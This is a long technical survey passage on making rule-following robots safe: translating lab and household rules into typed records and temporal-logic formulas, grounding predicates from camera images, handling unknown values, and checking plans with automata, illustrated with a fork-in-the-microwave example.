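Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, chose typed records for laboratory rules. One of their examples reads "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." The rule concerns hydrochloric acid. Sodium hypochlorite is the active ingredient of bleach, and it releases toxic chlorine gas when it meets the acid. The record has six fields:

| Field | Value |
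|---|---|
| Constraint type | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | HCl, NaClO |
| State predicate | The destination container must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Action scope | pour, transfer, mix |
| Severity | High |
| Intervention | Block |

The translator has to add a lot, because the quoted sentence doesn't name the acid and mentions only mixing, although a robot will more often mix two liquids by pouring one into the other.

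To train the translator, Yang, Ji and colleagues collected 203 rules: 71 from laboratory manuals, 62 hazard statements from the chemical database PubChem, 50 that experts wrote for robot controllers, and 20 from chemical safety references. Paraphrasing turned these into 812 examples, an average of four wordings per rule. Five annotators with a background in chemistry or robotics reviewed every example and decided by majority vote. The examples are spread very unevenly across 15 constraint types, with 132 for chemical incompatibility and 20 for force limits, which is about five different rules at four wordings each.

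The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write the record when given the sentence. Fine-tuning makes the model assign a higher probability to the annotators' record. The final version, LabGuard-Hybrid, also restricts the output to the required format and uses pattern matching to find substance names, since the system can't track a substance whose name it doesn't recognise.

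Before using a record, a program checks that all required fields are present, each category is on the permitted list, the substances are in a registry, and the compiler can handle the predicate. The compiler then builds a monitor. The constraint type determines which ready-made check the monitor uses, the scope determines which actions trigger it, and the substances and predicate supply its parameters. The last two fields determine what happens after a violation.

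Suppose the robot is about to pour hydrochloric acid into a beaker of bleach. Pouring is in the scope, so the monitor becomes active. It looks up the acid and the beaker's contents in a table of incompatible pairs, finds the pair and blocks the action. This check uses no language model and no simulation of the reaction, so it detects only pairs that somebody has entered in the table.

### How good the translations were

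For the main test, Yang, Ji and colleagues trained the translator on three of the four sources and tested it on the remaining one, rotating through all four. They then attached the resulting monitors to a robot in LabUtopia, a simulated laboratory.

| Translator | Action-scope F1 | Predicate exactly right | Unsafe events | False interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching only | 58.7 | 15.8% | 34.2% | 8.3% |
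| Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning | 62.4 | 11.4% | 39.5% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B with fine-tuning | 75.3 | 19.6% | 28.7% | 7.5% |
| LabGuard-Hybrid | 79.4 | 23.1% | 23.8% | 6.2% |

F1 combines the share of listed actions that belong in the scope with the share of actions belonging in the scope that are listed. A perfect translator would score 100. (Another table in the paper gives 76.5 for what appears to be the same setting.) False interventions are false blocks plus cases where the system needlessly modified a safe action.

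The paper's summary states that LabGuard reduces unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8% "after monitor compilation". The 39.5% comes from monitors built from the translations of Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning. The two numbers therefore compare a poor translator with a better one, though the wording could easily suggest a comparison between having no monitors and having them. Simple pattern matching did better than the poor translator, with 34.2%.

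A different test replays 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe, and does include a robot without a safety layer. Without the layer, the scoring counts 7 of the 70 as caught. LabGuard-Hybrid's monitors catch 41, and monitors built from the annotators' own records catch 54. Better translation can't help with the other 16, because they need kinds of monitor that LabGuard doesn't have, such as one that tracks heat-producing reactions.

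The monitors work even though fewer than a quarter of the predicates are exactly right, partly because the scoring is strict. Yang, Ji and colleagues point out that even a more lenient score can count "temp > 80" and "80 < temp" as different, although they mean the same. They also argue that the ready-made checks and the registry supply most of what a monitor needs once the scope is right. Their scripted scenarios support this. When the rules came from unfamiliar sources, the lenient score for predicates fell from 87.5 to 20.4, but the share of hazards caught fell only from 58.6% to 58.2%.

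But this also means the test barely depended on the predicates. The table of incompatible pairs can make up for a badly translated predicate about the acid and the bleach, but no table can correct a mistranslated number in "Do not heat above 60 degrees", because the number has to come from the sentence. I expect a test with more rules like this to produce worse results.

Another weakness is that the safety layer itself counted the unsafe events in the main simulation, so a violation for which no monitor existed could have gone uncounted. Yang, Ji and colleagues used an independent scorer only for a separate pouring task, where the full system reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode. A filter for joint limits and speed, which doesn't use the translated rules, reduced them to 0.9 on its own. None of the tests involved a real laboratory.

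### When a rule yields no monitor

LabGuard rejects or flags a rule's record if it fails validation, but this doesn't block the action the rule was meant to prevent. If a manual calls bleach "Javel water" and the registry doesn't contain that name, the compiler builds no monitor for the rule. The robot can then pour acid into the bleach unless another rule prevents it. Yang, Ji and colleagues don't describe any restriction on the robot while a rule is missing.

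SafeGate handles a similar gap by deferring the command when a hazard has no template. A designer could add the same default to LabGuard, so that if a rule fails validation, the robot may not use the substances or equipment the rule mentions until somebody corrects the record. This would cause false blocks, but people would notice them and fix the rule.

A record that is valid but wrong does more damage than an invalid one. If the translator leaves "pour" out of the scope, every field still has a permitted value, so the compiler builds a monitor that stays inactive while the robot pours.

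### Small words that change a formula

Temporal logic doesn't depend on a library of rule types, but the translator has to choose the right operator for every "until" and "unless". Take the sentence "Don't hand over the cup unless it has a lid." A model could translate it in two ways:

```
A   always ( hand_over(cup) → covered(cup) )

B   ¬hand_over(cup)  weak until  covered(cup)
```

Formulas A and B differ if the robot puts a lid on the cup, takes it off again to add milk, and hands the open cup to the child. This violates A but satisfies B, because B forbids the handover only until the cup is first covered. B is tempting because logicians sometimes call the weak until operator "unless".

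"Until" can go wrong in a similar way. For the sentence "Keep the door closed until the microwave is off", a literal translation would be C:

```
C   closed(microwave)  until  ¬on(microwave)

D   always ( on(microwave) → closed(microwave) )
```

A program evaluates C from the beginning of the trace, when the microwave hasn't started yet. The condition after "until" is therefore true immediately, which satisfies C even if the robot later opens the door of a running microwave. D has the intended meaning.

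Without the scope "always", the formula for Rule 1 applies only to the first position in the trace. The plan for the cup starts with open(microwave), so the condition about switch_on holds trivially there. The robot could then heat a fork at step 4 without violating the formula.

All of these formulas are well formed, and a quick test with a normal plan would not reveal the errors in B and C or the missing "always". Researchers make such mistakes too. In one figure, the Safety Chip paper translates "don't … before" with the strict "until", which adds the unwanted requirement described earlier. The worked example in its appendix correctly uses weak until.

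### Safeguards for the translation

Many systems remove the names of places and objects before translating a rule. *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) turns "Head to Walmart and then CVS" into "Head to A and then B". The model translates this as "eventually (A and eventually B)", and a program then restores the shop names. This way, the model only has to learn sentence patterns, not shop names. Restoring the names can cause errors, however. In the Safety Chip figure, the rule "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" ends up with "salmon" in place of "fish" and "freezer" in place of "fridge". The salmon may well be the only fish in the house, which would make the first change harmless, but in a kitchen with both a fridge and a freezer, the formula would require the fish to be in the wrong place.

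A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Constrained decoding gives zero probability to every token that would leave no valid completion. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) explains that this guarantees the finished text satisfies the constraint. If the constraint is the grammar of temporal logic, the model can't produce a formula with a missing bracket, but it can still produce a grammatical formula with the wrong meaning, such as B or C. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) notes the same problem with PDDL, where models write plausible descriptions that have the wrong meaning.

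Enforcing the grammar can make translations worse. *Seeing, Saying, Solving* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 27B on a dataset of 7,500 pairs of navigation sentences and formulas. The model was more accurate when the grammar appeared only in its prompt than when the decoder also enforced it. This is probably because blocking the model's most likely token can lead it to write a formula it would not otherwise have written. But in LabGuard, constrained decoding raised the action-scope F1 from 75.3 to 77.8, so both approaches are worth testing.

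SELP chooses its translation of each command by voting. A model writes 20 explanations and paraphrases of the command, and a fine-tuned translator produces 10 formulas for each. Spot, a software library for temporal logic, then sorts the 200 formulas into groups of logically equivalent ones, and SELP uses the largest group. Comparing only the text would miss some equivalent formulas, because "not both" and "at least one not" look different but mean the same.

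Wu and colleagues argue that if the translator is right more than half the time, the majority is right with high confidence. If the errors are independent, a translator with 60% accuracy would produce a correct majority among the 200 formulas more than 99% of the time. But all 200 come from the same sentence and the same translator, so their errors may not be independent. A translator that gets nine sentences out of ten right might misread the tenth every time, and voting would then confirm the mistake. For example, if it always reads "unless" as weak until, B would win the vote by a wide margin.

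Voting helps most against errors that vary from one attempt to the next. It could also show when to ask a person, since a winning group of 70 out of 200 attempts suggests that the sentence is ambiguous or hard to translate. SELP takes the largest group whatever its size.

SELP then turns the winning formula into an automaton, which checks each action the planner proposes. In one example, the planner gives "Goto A" a probability of 0.75, "Goto B" 0.19 and "Goto D" 0.04. The automaton shows that no continuation after going to A could satisfy the formula, so SELP sets A's probability to zero and rescales the rest, which puts B at about 0.76. The planner then chooses again. The automaton enforces the formula even if the formula is wrong. SELP completed 10.8% more drone tasks and 20.4% more robot-arm tasks in accordance with the command than the best competing planners. These results are for the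 whole system, so they don't show how much the voting contributed.

In **back-translation**, a program turns the formula back into a sentence so that the user can compare it with the original. A 2020 precursor, *Learning a natural-language to LTL executable semantic parser for grounded robotics*, trained its translator both to write the formula and to reconstruct the original command, but no person checked the result.

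If a language model writes the sentence, it can hide the error. Given the strict "until" formula about the pie, it might well write "Don't pick up the pie before the fish is in the fridge", which is what the user originally said. Fixed rules for each operator are safer because they would produce something clumsy but exact, such as "The fish must at some point be in the fridge, and until then the robot must not hold the pie." SELP already used a program of this kind to turn randomly generated formulas into stiff English for its training data, before GPT-3.5 made the sentences more natural. For a parent who doesn't read logic, short example traces may be easier still, such as "Lid on, lid off, hand over. Should the robot be allowed to do this?"

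Yang, Raman and colleagues have experts in temporal logic approve every formula, and they cite earlier research in which even experts found checking a formula easier than writing one. They measured the effect in VirtualHome, a simulated household, on 20 tasks with up to five rules each. They used GPT-4 both to plan the actions and to translate the rules into formulas.

| | Four rooms: no rule broken | Four rooms: task done | Household objects: no rule broken | Household objects: task done |
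|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only in the planner's prompt | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Translated rules, unreviewed | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Translated rules, reviewed | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

Even the unreviewed translations prevented many violations, but they also made the robot fail at tasks it could otherwise do, because some formulas forbade the wrong things. The 100% result depends on generous assumptions, including that the true value of every predicate is known, which the simulator supplied. The reviewed formulas were also the standard for judging violations, so the result would not reveal a mistake the experts overlooked.

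### Leaving the rules in ordinary language

*SAFEMIND* (2025) argues against translating rules into logic when evaluating robots, because ordinary language varies too much for a program to map instructions to logic reliably. Its benchmark contains thousands of different instructions, so it keeps the constraints as sentences and asks GPT-4 whether an action sequence violates them.

The same paper's robot agent also stores its safety knowledge as sentences. One forbids placing electronic devices near water and explains that water can cause short circuits. A model can apply this sentence to a hearing aid next to a fish tank, even if nobody had thought of hearing aids. A formal rule would need the predicates electronic(hearing_aid) and near(hearing_aid, water), and would miss the danger if either were absent from the world state.

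SAFEMIND defines its constraints mathematically, as a condition that must hold in every state, an action that must come before another, or an action that must fall within a time window. The dispute is about how to translate a written rule into such a definition, not about the use of logic itself. For a rule such as "switch off the stove within two steps", a program can count the steps exactly if the actions to count are specified, so there is little reason to leave the counting to a model.

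*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) was an early Google DeepMind test of model-judged rules on real robots. Language models proposed tasks for a fleet of robots in four office buildings, and the robots carried out 77,000 trials over seven months. The prompts contained a "robot constitution", whose first rule was that a robot may not injure a human being. The next two rules, self-protection and then obedience, reversed Isaac Asimov's order because the researchers worried more about people asking for tasks that would endanger the robots. Other rules excluded tasks involving living things, sharp objects, electrical objects, anything heavier than a book and anything that needs two arms.

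A model proposed tasks under these rules, and a second prompt with the same rules filtered them. In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, people judged 31 unsafe or infeasible. The filter rejected 17 of these, or 55%. It also rejected 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks. The 14 tasks it missed were all meant for remote control by a person, and the operators turned them down.

The filter did much better in a test with deliberately dangerous proposals. It rejected 34 of 36 with the constitution in its prompt, but only 4 of 36 without it. The prompt for this test encouraged blatant proposals, such as poking somebody with a pen, which are probably easier to recognise than the unsuitable tasks that come up in ordinary work.

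Today's models would probably score higher than a model from 2024. But as Ahn and colleagues cautioned, a prompt still doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. They therefore added protections that didn't depend on a model. The robots stopped when the force on a joint exceeded a limit, people removed dangerous objects beforehand, and a supervisor kept every robot in sight unless its workspace was fenced off.

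The constitution also leaves a lot for a judge to interpret. It forbids interaction with objects that are "electrical, such as a computer or tablet". Read literally, this rules out the microwave and therefore the task with the cup. A model might read the rule more narrowly because of the examples, but it might not do so every time. With a formal rule, the designer would have to decide once which objects are forbidden.

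Models can break written rules even when the English is precise. In the Safety Chip experiment, experts also rewrote the rules in precise English, based on the reviewed formulas. The planner that had the rules only in its prompt obeyed the rewritten versions in 54% of the runs with four rooms and 62% of those with household objects, compared with 56% in both settings under the original wording. That planner had to complete the task and check its own compliance at the same time, so the result isn't direct evidence against using a separate judge.

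*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared a filter modelled on AutoRT's constitution with one modelled on RoboGuard, which translates its rules into temporal logic. In a controlled simulation, both filters were equally good at stopping forbidden actions before execution. Because the filters were imitations tested only in simulation, this is weak evidence about how either original system would handle an ambiguous sentence in a real kitchen.

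I think the choice between a formula and a model's judgement depends mostly on how often a sentence will be used. A laboratory might have two hundred rules that apply every day. People can translate these once, then review and test each formula. SAFEMIND's objection is much weaker in this case because nobody has to rely on an unreviewed translation. A user's new instruction gets no such review, and a model's judgement may be the only check available in time. A designer can use both checks and let either one block an action, but their false blocks add up.

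## Building the symbolic description of the surroundings that the checks read

Even if the formula for rule 1 is correct, the robot can still heat a fork if the world state is wrong. The program that tests the rule only looks up a value in that state, here metal_inside(microwave), and another part of the system has to set that value correctly from camera images.

### What connects a symbol to a thing

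In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which is how the symbols in a computer can mean something in themselves and not only to the people who interpret them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) recounts his example of a Chinese dictionary that defines every word in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese could look up one word after another without ever connecting the characters to a real object, such as a cup.

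Harnad proposed connecting a small set of elementary symbols to the senses and building all others from them. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises his proposal, perception first forms an image-like copy of the sensory input, then reduces it to the features that identify a category. Neither stage uses symbols, but together they give the elementary symbols something to refer to.

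A robot designer has to make sure that metal_inside(microwave) is true whenever there is metal in the microwave, but doesn't have to settle whether the robot understands the word "metal". Harnad's idea of building symbols from other symbols is still useful, because a program can define metal_inside(microwave) as "some x is in the microwave and x is metal". Then only "in" and "metal" need a connection to the camera. But an error in either one can make metal_inside(microwave) wrong too. For example, if the vision model mistakes a steel mug in the microwave for a ceramic one, metal(mug) is false and so is metal_inside(microwave).

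### Lists, graphs and probabilities

The simplest world state is a list of the predicates that are currently true. Any predicate not on the list is assumed to be false, which logicians call the closed-world assumption. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) filled such a list by querying a vision-language model. A template turns holding(bowl) into "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and the model answers yes or no from the current image.

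Before the first plan, the model has to answer a question about every predicate for every possible combination of objects. With ten objects, the relation nextto alone requires 90 answers, one for each ordered pair. During execution, the model answers questions only about the preconditions of the next action and, afterwards, about its effects. If an answer differs from the predicted value, the system repeats the full set of questions and makes a new plan.

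A scene graph, such as the network of regions and objects in Ravichandran and colleagues' system, stores similar facts as links, for example "in" or "on". Building one typically starts with a detector that finds the objects in each image and a depth camera that provides their positions. A program then merges detections that probably show the same object and works out many of the links from the geometry.

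The links matter for rule 1 because a spoon is often inside something else. If the world state contains in(spoon, cup) and in(cup, microwave), the formula for rule 1 matches only the cup, which is not metal. A program has to follow the links from the microwave through the cup to find the spoon. With a plain list, the designer needs an extra rule that whatever is in the cup is also in whatever contains the cup.

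A system can keep either kind of description current by applying the listed effects of each action, taking new readings from images, or doing both. The value of hot(cup) has to come from the effects of switch_on, but the listed effects don't include anything that people do, such as a child dropping a fork into the cup. Also, no action in the plan makes hot(cup) false, so an hour later the robot would still refuse to bring the cold cup to the daughter. To fix this, the designer can make hot(cup) expire after a set time or add an infrared thermometer.

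A belief state replaces true and false with probabilities. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, let a vision-language model answer "true", "false" or "null" to each question, where "null" means that the image doesn't show enough. They don't use the answer itself, but the probabilities that the model assigns to the three words:

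```
p         =  P(true) / ( P(true) + P(false) )
             or 0.5, if "null" is the most likely answer

new odds  =  old odds × p / (1 − p)
```

Suppose the system starts with even odds on metal_inside(microwave), and the first image gives p = 0.2. The odds fall to 1 to 4, and a second image with the same result lowers them to 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. A "null" answer multiplies the odds by one, which leaves them unchanged.

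The program then multiplies the probabilities of the individual predicates to get a probability for each complete world state, and discards states that the rules of the domain exclude. It collects the most probable states until their total probability reaches a threshold θ, and looks for a plan that works from all of them. In one task, a bowl may be in view or in a closed cabinet, so the plan opens the cabinet first, which works in both cases.

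The choice of θ determines whether the plan accounts for the metal. If the probability of metal is 6%, the state without metal is enough to meet θ = 0.9, so the planner ignores the other state. At θ = 0.95, it must consider both. Azran and colleagues call an action safe if its preconditions hold in every state considered, which bounds the probability of an unverified action at 1 − θ. A 10% risk may be acceptable for fetching a bowl, but not for microwaving a fork. The bound also depends on the probabilities being accurate.

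In ViPlan's simulated household tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the vision model, switching from planning with a single true-or-false state to this method raised the success rate from 40.0% to 86.7% on simple tasks, from 21.4% to 57.1% on medium ones and from 0% to 66.7% on hard ones. These percentages could come from as few as 15, 14 and 9 trials, respectively. Azran and colleagues also had to leave out the types of task on which their planning software sometimes did not finish.

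Multiplying the odds treats each new image as independent evidence. But two images of the same enamelled steel mug from the same angle will probably mislead the model in the same way, so the belief becomes more certain while staying wrong. Azran and colleagues prove that enough readings lead to a plan that works from the true state. Their proof requires the model to give the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one every time the predicate is visible, which is not the case for the steel mug.

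Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026), in *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, propose storing a source and a confidence with each fact. In their example, a robot has to fasten a screw:

```
screw_12   thread size   M3          camera model     0.70
hole_A     thread size   M3          design drawing   1.00
hole_A     material      aluminium   knowledge base   1.00
```

The source is useful for the metal rule too, because a product database can identify a mug as steel when a camera can't. However, the proposal includes no experiments, and its example loses track of confidence. When the planner checks whether the screw fits the hole, it gets only "true", without the 0.70 confidence of the thread size on which the answer depends. Wickramarachchi and colleagues intend the planner to hold back facts with low confidence, but they set no threshold. Even when the drawing has a confidence of 1.00,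 the part on the bench may be the wrong one.

### What symbols keep and what they lose

Neural networks represent an image or a sentence as an embedding, a long list of numbers that they learn during training. Symbols have the advantage, as Cohen and colleagues point out, that existing tools can test whether a symbolic model of a system meets a specification and produce a counterexample that explains a failure.

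But symbols lose detail. In the world state, metal(cup) is either true or false, while an embedding of the image might preserve that the cup's gold rim is thin, worn in places and more like paint than metal. However, nobody can write rule 1 directly as a condition on the numbers in an embedding. Somebody has to train a classifier that turns them into "metal" or "not metal", and its output is a predicate again. If the difference between a metal rim and a metal spoon matters, the designer can add a predicate such as metal_trim(x), if the vision model can recognise such trim.

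### Exploring first and planning afterwards

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* describes a system that collects its predicates before it plans. During exploration, a vision-language model receives the goal, the current image, the facts collected so far, and the permitted moves, which are going somewhere, opening or closing something, looking around, and finishing. The model proposes facts, such as on(wineglass, kitchentable), and picks the next move.

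A conventional program decides which facts to record. It records that an object is in or on something only if several viewpoints support this or the robot has successfully handled the object, for instance by picking it up briefly. The program also links each name to one object, so that "wineglass" always refers to the same glass. Exploration ends when the program has all the objects and relations that the goal requires, the model decides to finish, or the allotted steps run out.

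The planning phase uses no images. A language model writes the plan token by token under constrained decoding, which enforced a grammar in the last section but here permits tokens based on the predicted world state. While the dishwasher is closed, the model can't write "putin wineglass dishwasher", because that action's preconditions don't hold. Once the model has written "open dishwasher", a program updates the predicted state with the effects of opening it, and the model can then write the "putin" action. A permitted action can still be useless, so a tree search tries several continuations and estimates how far each one ends from the goal.

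The researchers tested the system on 200 tasks in VirtualHome and 134 in ALFWorld, another household simulator. They used three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The baselines were models that chose one action at a time from the current image and received the same feedback when an action failed.

| | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration and planning, Qwen3.5 4B | 94.5% | 90.3% |
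| Exploration and planning, Qwen3.5 9B | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| Exploration and planning, Qwen3.5 27B | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| One action at a time, Qwen3.5 27B | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| One action at a time, Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0% | 50.8% |
| One action at a time, RoboBrain 2.0 32B (made for robots) | 27.0% | 9.7% |

The smallest model with exploration and planning beat the 27B model without them by 32 percentage points in VirtualHome and 63 in ALFWorld. The smallest model's lead over Gemini in VirtualHome was not statistically significant. In ALFWorld, the planning phase needed both its constraints and its search. The 27B model solved 32.3% of the tasks with only the constraints, 29.2% with only the search, and 95.5% with both. A parser took the symbolic goal from the benchmark's own annotations, which a household robot wouldn't have, so the system couldn't misunderstand the instruction.

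Most of the remaining failures came from exploration. Averaged over the three model sizes, 2.3% of the VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of the ALFWorld tasks failed because the recorded state was incomplete or wrong. In a typical case, the model didn't recognise a small, low-contrast object from a distance, such as a fork on a tabletop of similar colour. Another 1.0% of the ALFWorld tasks failed after the system had acquired a usable state.

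### Executable does not mean safe

The paper describes its plans as executable by construction, meaning that under the PDDL model, every action's preconditions hold when the plan reaches it. This guarantee applies in the simulator only if the PDDL model is sound and exploration has linked the names to the right objects. It doesn't cover injuries or damage, and the tests didn't measure them.

A plan that microwaves a fork still counts as executable unless the designer adds rule 1 to the preconditions of switch_on. Even then, the planner avoids only recorded forks, and the exploration phase records only what the goal requires. "Heat the cup" requires the cup and the microwave, so exploration need not check for a fork at the back of the microwave. If no fork is recorded, metal_inside(microwave) counts as false and the planner may switch the microwave on. To prevent this, the designer would also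 have to add the predicates in the safety rules to the list of facts that exploration must establish. For rule 1, the robot would then have to look inside the microwave and identify the material of everything in it, which takes longer than finding one cup.

### When the value is unknown

Suppose the cup is full of cappuccino and the camera can't see through the foam. The system doesn't know whether there is a spoon in it. The designer has four basic choices:

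| The system … | A spoon is under the foam | There is only coffee |
|---|---|---|
| treats the unknown as false | The microwave starts: missed hazard | The microwave starts |
| treats the unknown as dangerous | The robot stops | The robot stops: false block |
| looks again | The robot stops if it finds the spoon | The microwave starts after a delay, if the new view is clear |
| asks a person | The robot stops if the person knows about the spoon | The microwave starts after the answer |

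The closed-world assumption treats an unknown value as false, which lets the microwave start, as in the Python function for rule 1. If the designer rephrases the predicate so that the guard requires metal_free(microwave) to be true, the same assumption keeps the microwave off. The two guards would behave the same in a test with a fully visible cup.

Blocking an action whenever a value is unknown is simple and prevents this missed hazard, but it would also stop a robot that can never see to the bottom of a cup from heating a drink.

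Before it can look again, the system has to distinguish "unknown" from "false". *Seeing is Believing* (2025) describes a planner that does this by changing a predicate only when the vision model can confidently determine whether it is true. The planner can also plan actions solely to gather information. For the cup, the robot could stir with a wooden stick or feel for a handle. Looking again doesn't help if the property is invisible from every angle, like the metal in the enamelled steel mug. The designer therefore has to limit the number of attempts and specify what happens after the last one.

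The last choice is to ask a person. Bajaj, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding from an AI and Cognitive Science Lens*, describe a survey drone that asks its operator about something it can't identify. SafeGate also asks questions, but about gaps in the command, before there is a plan. Someone who made the coffee can answer at once, but someone in the next room may say "no, go ahead" without checking. If the robot asks about every cup, people will probably start to approve without thinking.

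Combining them makes sense for rule 1. The microwave stays off while the value is unknown, and the robot looks again if another view could help. If the value is still unknown, the robot asks. For a predicate with little at stake, such as whether a drawer is open, the robot can assume a value and correct it later.

Azran and colleagues' belief state needs no separate rule for the unknown value at first. If the first answer is "null", metal_inside(microwave) stays at 0.5, and any θ above 0.5 makes the planner consider the state with metal. But if earlier images had already lowered the probability to 2%, a "null" answer leaves it at 2%, so a spoon that somebody adds along with the foam would go unnoticed.

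### How often vision-language models misread predicates

Merler and colleagues measured how often models read individual predicates correctly. With coloured blocks on a table, the stronger models were almost perfect on "left of", "right of" and "on". In the simulated household, even the strongest models stayed below 90% accuracy on "next to", "open" and "reachable". Averaged over five open models, planning from predicates that the model had read solved 46% of the block tasks but only 5% of the household tasks. Having models choose the household actions directly solved 34%.

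A later version of the study adds GPT-5.2, which did about as well as GPT-4.1. Newer models may do better, but even a high score on these predicates would not show that a model can describe the cup well enough for a check, because none of the household predicates concerns material or temperature.

When the model wrongly read a precondition as false, the planner got stuck. When it wrongly read one as true, the robot kept attempting an impossible action. The simulator rejected these attempts and left the scene unchanged, so they did no harm. A real microwave wouldn't stop a robot from putting a fork in it, so a misread guard would be more dangerous than these tests suggest.

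*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* reports much lower failure rates, 2.3% and 4.5%, but these are per task rather than per reading. Its system also needs only a few facts per task and confirms locations from several viewpoints.

### How errors add up

Small error rates add up quickly when a task needs many readings. If each reading is 98% correct and the errors are independent, the probability that all n readings are correct is 0.98ⁿ:

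```
one check with 5 readings        0.98^5    =  90.4%
a long task with 100 readings    0.98^100  =  13.3%
```

Merler and colleagues count up to 120 readings in a single household episode, so 100 readings is realistic. If each reading is correct 90% of the time, five readings would all be correct only 59% of the time.

Many errors have no effect on safety, such as recording a closed bedroom drawer as open, and others cause a false block, so 87% is not the accident rate for long tasks. A missed hazard under rule 1 happens only when there is metal in the microwave and the system fails to detect it. If one cup in a hundred contains metal and the system overlooks 2% of those, it misses metal once in 5,000 cups.

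But a predicate's overall accuracy doesn't show how often the system overlooks metal. If one cup in a hundred contains metal, a model that always outputs "no metal" is 99% accurate but misses every cup with metal in it. The designer therefore needs the error rate for cups that contain metal, and has to include enough of them in the test to measure it.

The errors are rarely independent either. Steam on the lens affects every reading, and if the system confuses two cups, everything it has recorded about both is wrong. When errors occur together like this, more than 13.3% of tasks finish without any error, but voting over several readings helps less, as with SELP's translations. Five independent readings at 98% accuracy would produce a wrong majority about once in 13,000 cases, while five from the same blurred image can be wrong as often as a single reading, once in 50.

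A second vision model is a weak safeguard because the same foam would block its camera's view. An inductive sensor in the surface where the robot puts the cup down can detect a steel spoon that no camera can see, although a thin gold rim might not trigger it.

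## Checking a whole plan before the first action

Given a formula for each rule and an initial world state, a program can check the planner's complete list of actions before the robot moves. Rejecting a plan at this stage takes some computing time, but a failed trial on a robot can destroy equipment such as a microwave. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, count RoboGuard and SafeGate among the checks that can replace physical trials. To decide whether a sequence of actions satisfies a formula about order and time, the program usually converts the formula into an automaton.

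### From a formula to an automaton

An automaton has a small number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. It reads the plan one position at a time, and each position holds a predicted world state and the action taken in that state. A world state describes the kitchen, while an automaton state records only what the rule still requires.

One way to build the automaton is to work out, after each position, what is left of the formula. "Always p" is equivalent to "p now, and always p from the next position on". For rule 1, p is "if the robot switches the microwave on, there is no metal inside". If p is true at the current position, the original formula remains, so the automaton stays in the same state. If p is false, nothing later in the plan can make up for it. Rule 1 therefore needs only two states, "kept" and "broken":

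```
kept    →  broken    if the action is switch_on(microwave)
                     and metal_inside(microwave) is true
kept    →  kept      in every other case
broken  →  broken    in every case
```

The automaton starts in "kept", and the plan satisfies the rule if the automaton is still there after the last action.

### A fork in the microwave

Suppose there is a fork in the microwave, and the world state includes it. The planner ignores the fork and produces a plan that puts the cup in next to it. To keep the table short, this plan ends once the microwave is off.

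| Step | Action | Metal inside before the action? | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | open(microwave) | Yes | kept → kept |
| 1 | pick(cup) | Yes | kept → kept |
| 2 | put_in(cup, microwave) | Yes | kept → kept |
| 3 | close(microwave) | Yes | kept → kept |
| 4 | switch_on(microwave) | Yes | kept → broken |
| 5 | wait | Yes | broken → broken |
| 6 | switch_off(microwave) | Yes | broken → broken |

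The fork is inside from the start, but the automaton changes state only at step 4, because rule 1 permits a fork in a microwave that is off. The program can now tell the planner which step broke which rule. A sensible repair takes the fork out first:

| Step | Action | Metal inside before the action? | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | open(microwave) | Yes | kept → kept |
| 1 | pick(fork) | Yes | kept → kept |
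| 2 | put_on(fork, counter) | No | kept → kept |
| 3 | pick(cup) | No | kept → kept |
| 4 | put_in(cup, microwave) | No | kept → kept |
| 5 | close(microwave) | No | kept → kept |
| 6 | switch_on(microwave) | No | kept → kept |
| 7 | wait | No | kept → kept |
| 8 | switch_off(microwave) | No | kept → kept |

The third column changes after step 1 because one effect of pick(fork) is that the fork is no longer in the microwave. If the developer had left out this effect, the program would still predict metal at step 6 and reject the repaired plan, which would be a false block.

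### Rules that need a memory

Rule 3, which requires the robot to switch the microwave off within three steps, needs more states. Once the robot has switched the microwave on, the rest of the plan must satisfy rule 3 and also contain a switch_off at one of the next three positions. After one "wait", two positions are left. Each of these remainders becomes a state of its own:

| State | What the rest of the plan must do | After switch_on | After switch_off | After any other action |
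|---|---|---|---|---|
| calm | Obey rule 3 | due 3 | calm | calm |
| due 3 | Also switch off within 3 positions | due 2 | calm | due 2 |
| due 2 | Also switch off within 2 positions | due 1 | calm | due 1 |
| due 1 | Also switch off at the next position | broken | calm | broken |
| broken | Nothing can satisfy the rule | broken | broken | broken |

In the repaired plan, steps 6 to 8 take this automaton from calm to due 3, then to due 2 and back to calm. The automaton's own states track the deadline, whereas the contract that Obi and colleagues' SafeGate would use for the cup would need a counter in the world state.

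A plan that ends in "due 2" has not yet broken the rule, but it leaves the microwave running. Designers therefore mark some states as accepting, here only "calm", and require the plan to end in one of them. Standard temporal logic describes traces that never end, so its tools use Büchi automata, which accept an infinite trace if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. A program can turn a finite plan into an infinite trace by having the robot do nothing forever after the last step. If the plan leaves the microwave on, the extended trace breaks rule 3 within three positions.

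A program can run a separate automaton for each rule side by side, or join the formulas with "and" and build a single automaton, which can become large. Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, note that a well-known translation can produce up to 2ⁿ states for a formula with n operators, but that formulas in practice are usually short and the automata often much smaller.

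### The Safety Chip

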